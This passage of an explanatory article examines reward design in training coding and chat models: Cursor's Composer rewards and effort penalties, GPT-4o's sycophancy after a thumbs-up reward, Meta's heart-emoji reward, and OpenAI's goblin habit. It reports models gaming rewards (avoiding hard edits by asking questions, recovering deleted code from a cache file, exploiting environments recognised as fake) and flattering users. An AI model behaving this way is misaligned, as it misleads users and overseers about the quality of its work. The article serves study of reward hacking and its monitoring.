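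All three measures could also improve if the model avoided difficult edits. For example, if users keep 95% of edits on 60 easy requests and 50% on 40 hard ones, a model that edits every time will have 77 of its 100 edits kept. If it asks a question instead on half of the hard requests, users keep 67 of 80 edits, or 84%. The share goes up, but users get ten fewer useful edits. A question is also usually quicker to write than an edit, and it gives the user less to complain about.

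Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's gains. But the reported results don't show how often each version edited, or whether the test came before or after Cursor fixed the second loophole, so outsiders can't rule out this explanation.

### What else Cursor rewards in Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes auxiliary rewards in simulated training for good coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor also watches for unwanted habits during training and sometimes adds rewards to correct them. In one case, the model left long chains of thought in code comments, and in another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

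Cursor also penalises effort, using the formula

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before. The report doesn't give the values of k and q, so this table uses k = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Effort so far | Total penalty | Cost of further effort, per unit |
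|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

The penalties are meant to make the model finish easy tasks quickly while still working for a long time on hard ones. Cursor reports that they taught the model efficient habits, such as calling several tools at once. But they penalize the first steps most heavily, whereas Alibaba's gated penalty for shopping queries exempted the first tokens of reasoning. The pressure to skip reasoning is therefore strongest on short tasks, including any that look easy but aren't.

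The penalty might have encouraged the model to reason in code comments. The formula counts thinking tokens and tool-calling tokens separately, and a comment the model writes while editing a file presumably counts as tool-calling tokens. If thinking tokens had the higher weight, moving reasoning into comments would reduce the penalty. The report doesn't give the weights or this explanation, so it is a guess.

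Like DeepSeek with DeepSeek-V3.2, Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so small bonuses aren't magnified when every rollout is correct. Cursor doesn't disclose the weight of the auxiliary rewards relative to correctness, and it reports no ablation of them. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, but too much else changed between the models to tell whether the auxiliary rewards reduced accuracy.

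### User feedback and flattery in GPT-4o

User reactions can also reward behaviour that the developer doesn't want. OpenAI's GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but OpenAI also trains it on several rewards at once. In April 2025, an update made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

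An added reward can do this even if the primary one doesn't change. A flattering answer earns a higher total reward if it gains more from user feedback than it loses on the primary reward, just as a language bonus can outweigh a loss of accuracy.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights or separate results for each change, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

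Meta has published a more controlled comparison, also on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart emoji to a response. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness and safety the same but setting the weight for the predicted heart to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised heart reactions by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 by 28%.

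Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model's tone became bubblier, and when Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them.

Hearts are a very sparse signal, since even satisfied users rarely give one. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase raises the rate from roughly 10 to 13 per 10,000.

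### A personality reward that spread goblins

A style reward can also spread a habit to conversations where the developer never applied the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI found the source after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same problems. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

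The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But creature words became more common during training both with and without that prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. The habit probably spread between prompts the way refusals can spread from hard questions to easy ones. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which it uses a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the habit again. It found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

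OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it still had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

### What users notice and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done are less forgiving. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack exposes a flaw to fix.

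The argument's weak point is its assumption that the reward truly captures what users want, because such a reward would have no loopholes in either setting. Cursor explains how the problem was discovered in only one of its two cases, and there its own monitoring revealed it. Users probably noticed some needless questions, but someone still had to connect them with a falling edit rate and a fault in the reward.

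Developers can monitor simulated training too. In Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks, the model had to rebuild features that another agent had deleted from a program. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this and similar workarounds with automated monitoring tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a separate agent that searched the training environments for exploits. The developers fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found no more.

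One clear advantage of real use is that the model has no fake environment to detect and exploit. In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

The GPT-4o update is mixed evidence for Cursor's argument. Wide use exposed the model's sycophancy quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and began withdrawing it on Monday. But a small group of users had tried the model in an A/B test before the launch and seemed to like it. Although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, OpenAI released the model, partly because of the users' approval. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy.

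The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it included the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well in it. Meta's live test has the same limitation, since it confirmed that users gave more hearts but not that the responses were more useful. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

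Users notice some code failures quickly. Heule and Katz describe a user pasting in an error message as a reliable sign that the agent failed, and a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that it succeeded. But users can also move on from code that works today and will be hard to maintain. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, too soon for most maintenance problems to appear.

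*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, suggests that this delay matters. Development sped up at first, but the gain vanished after two months, and the code became more complex than the extra activity alone could explain. The study covers Cursor as a whole and does not test Composer's training. Cursor also tracks how much of the agent's code remains after longer intervals. This would catch code that users soon rewrite, but needlessly complex code that nobody rewrites would still count as a success.
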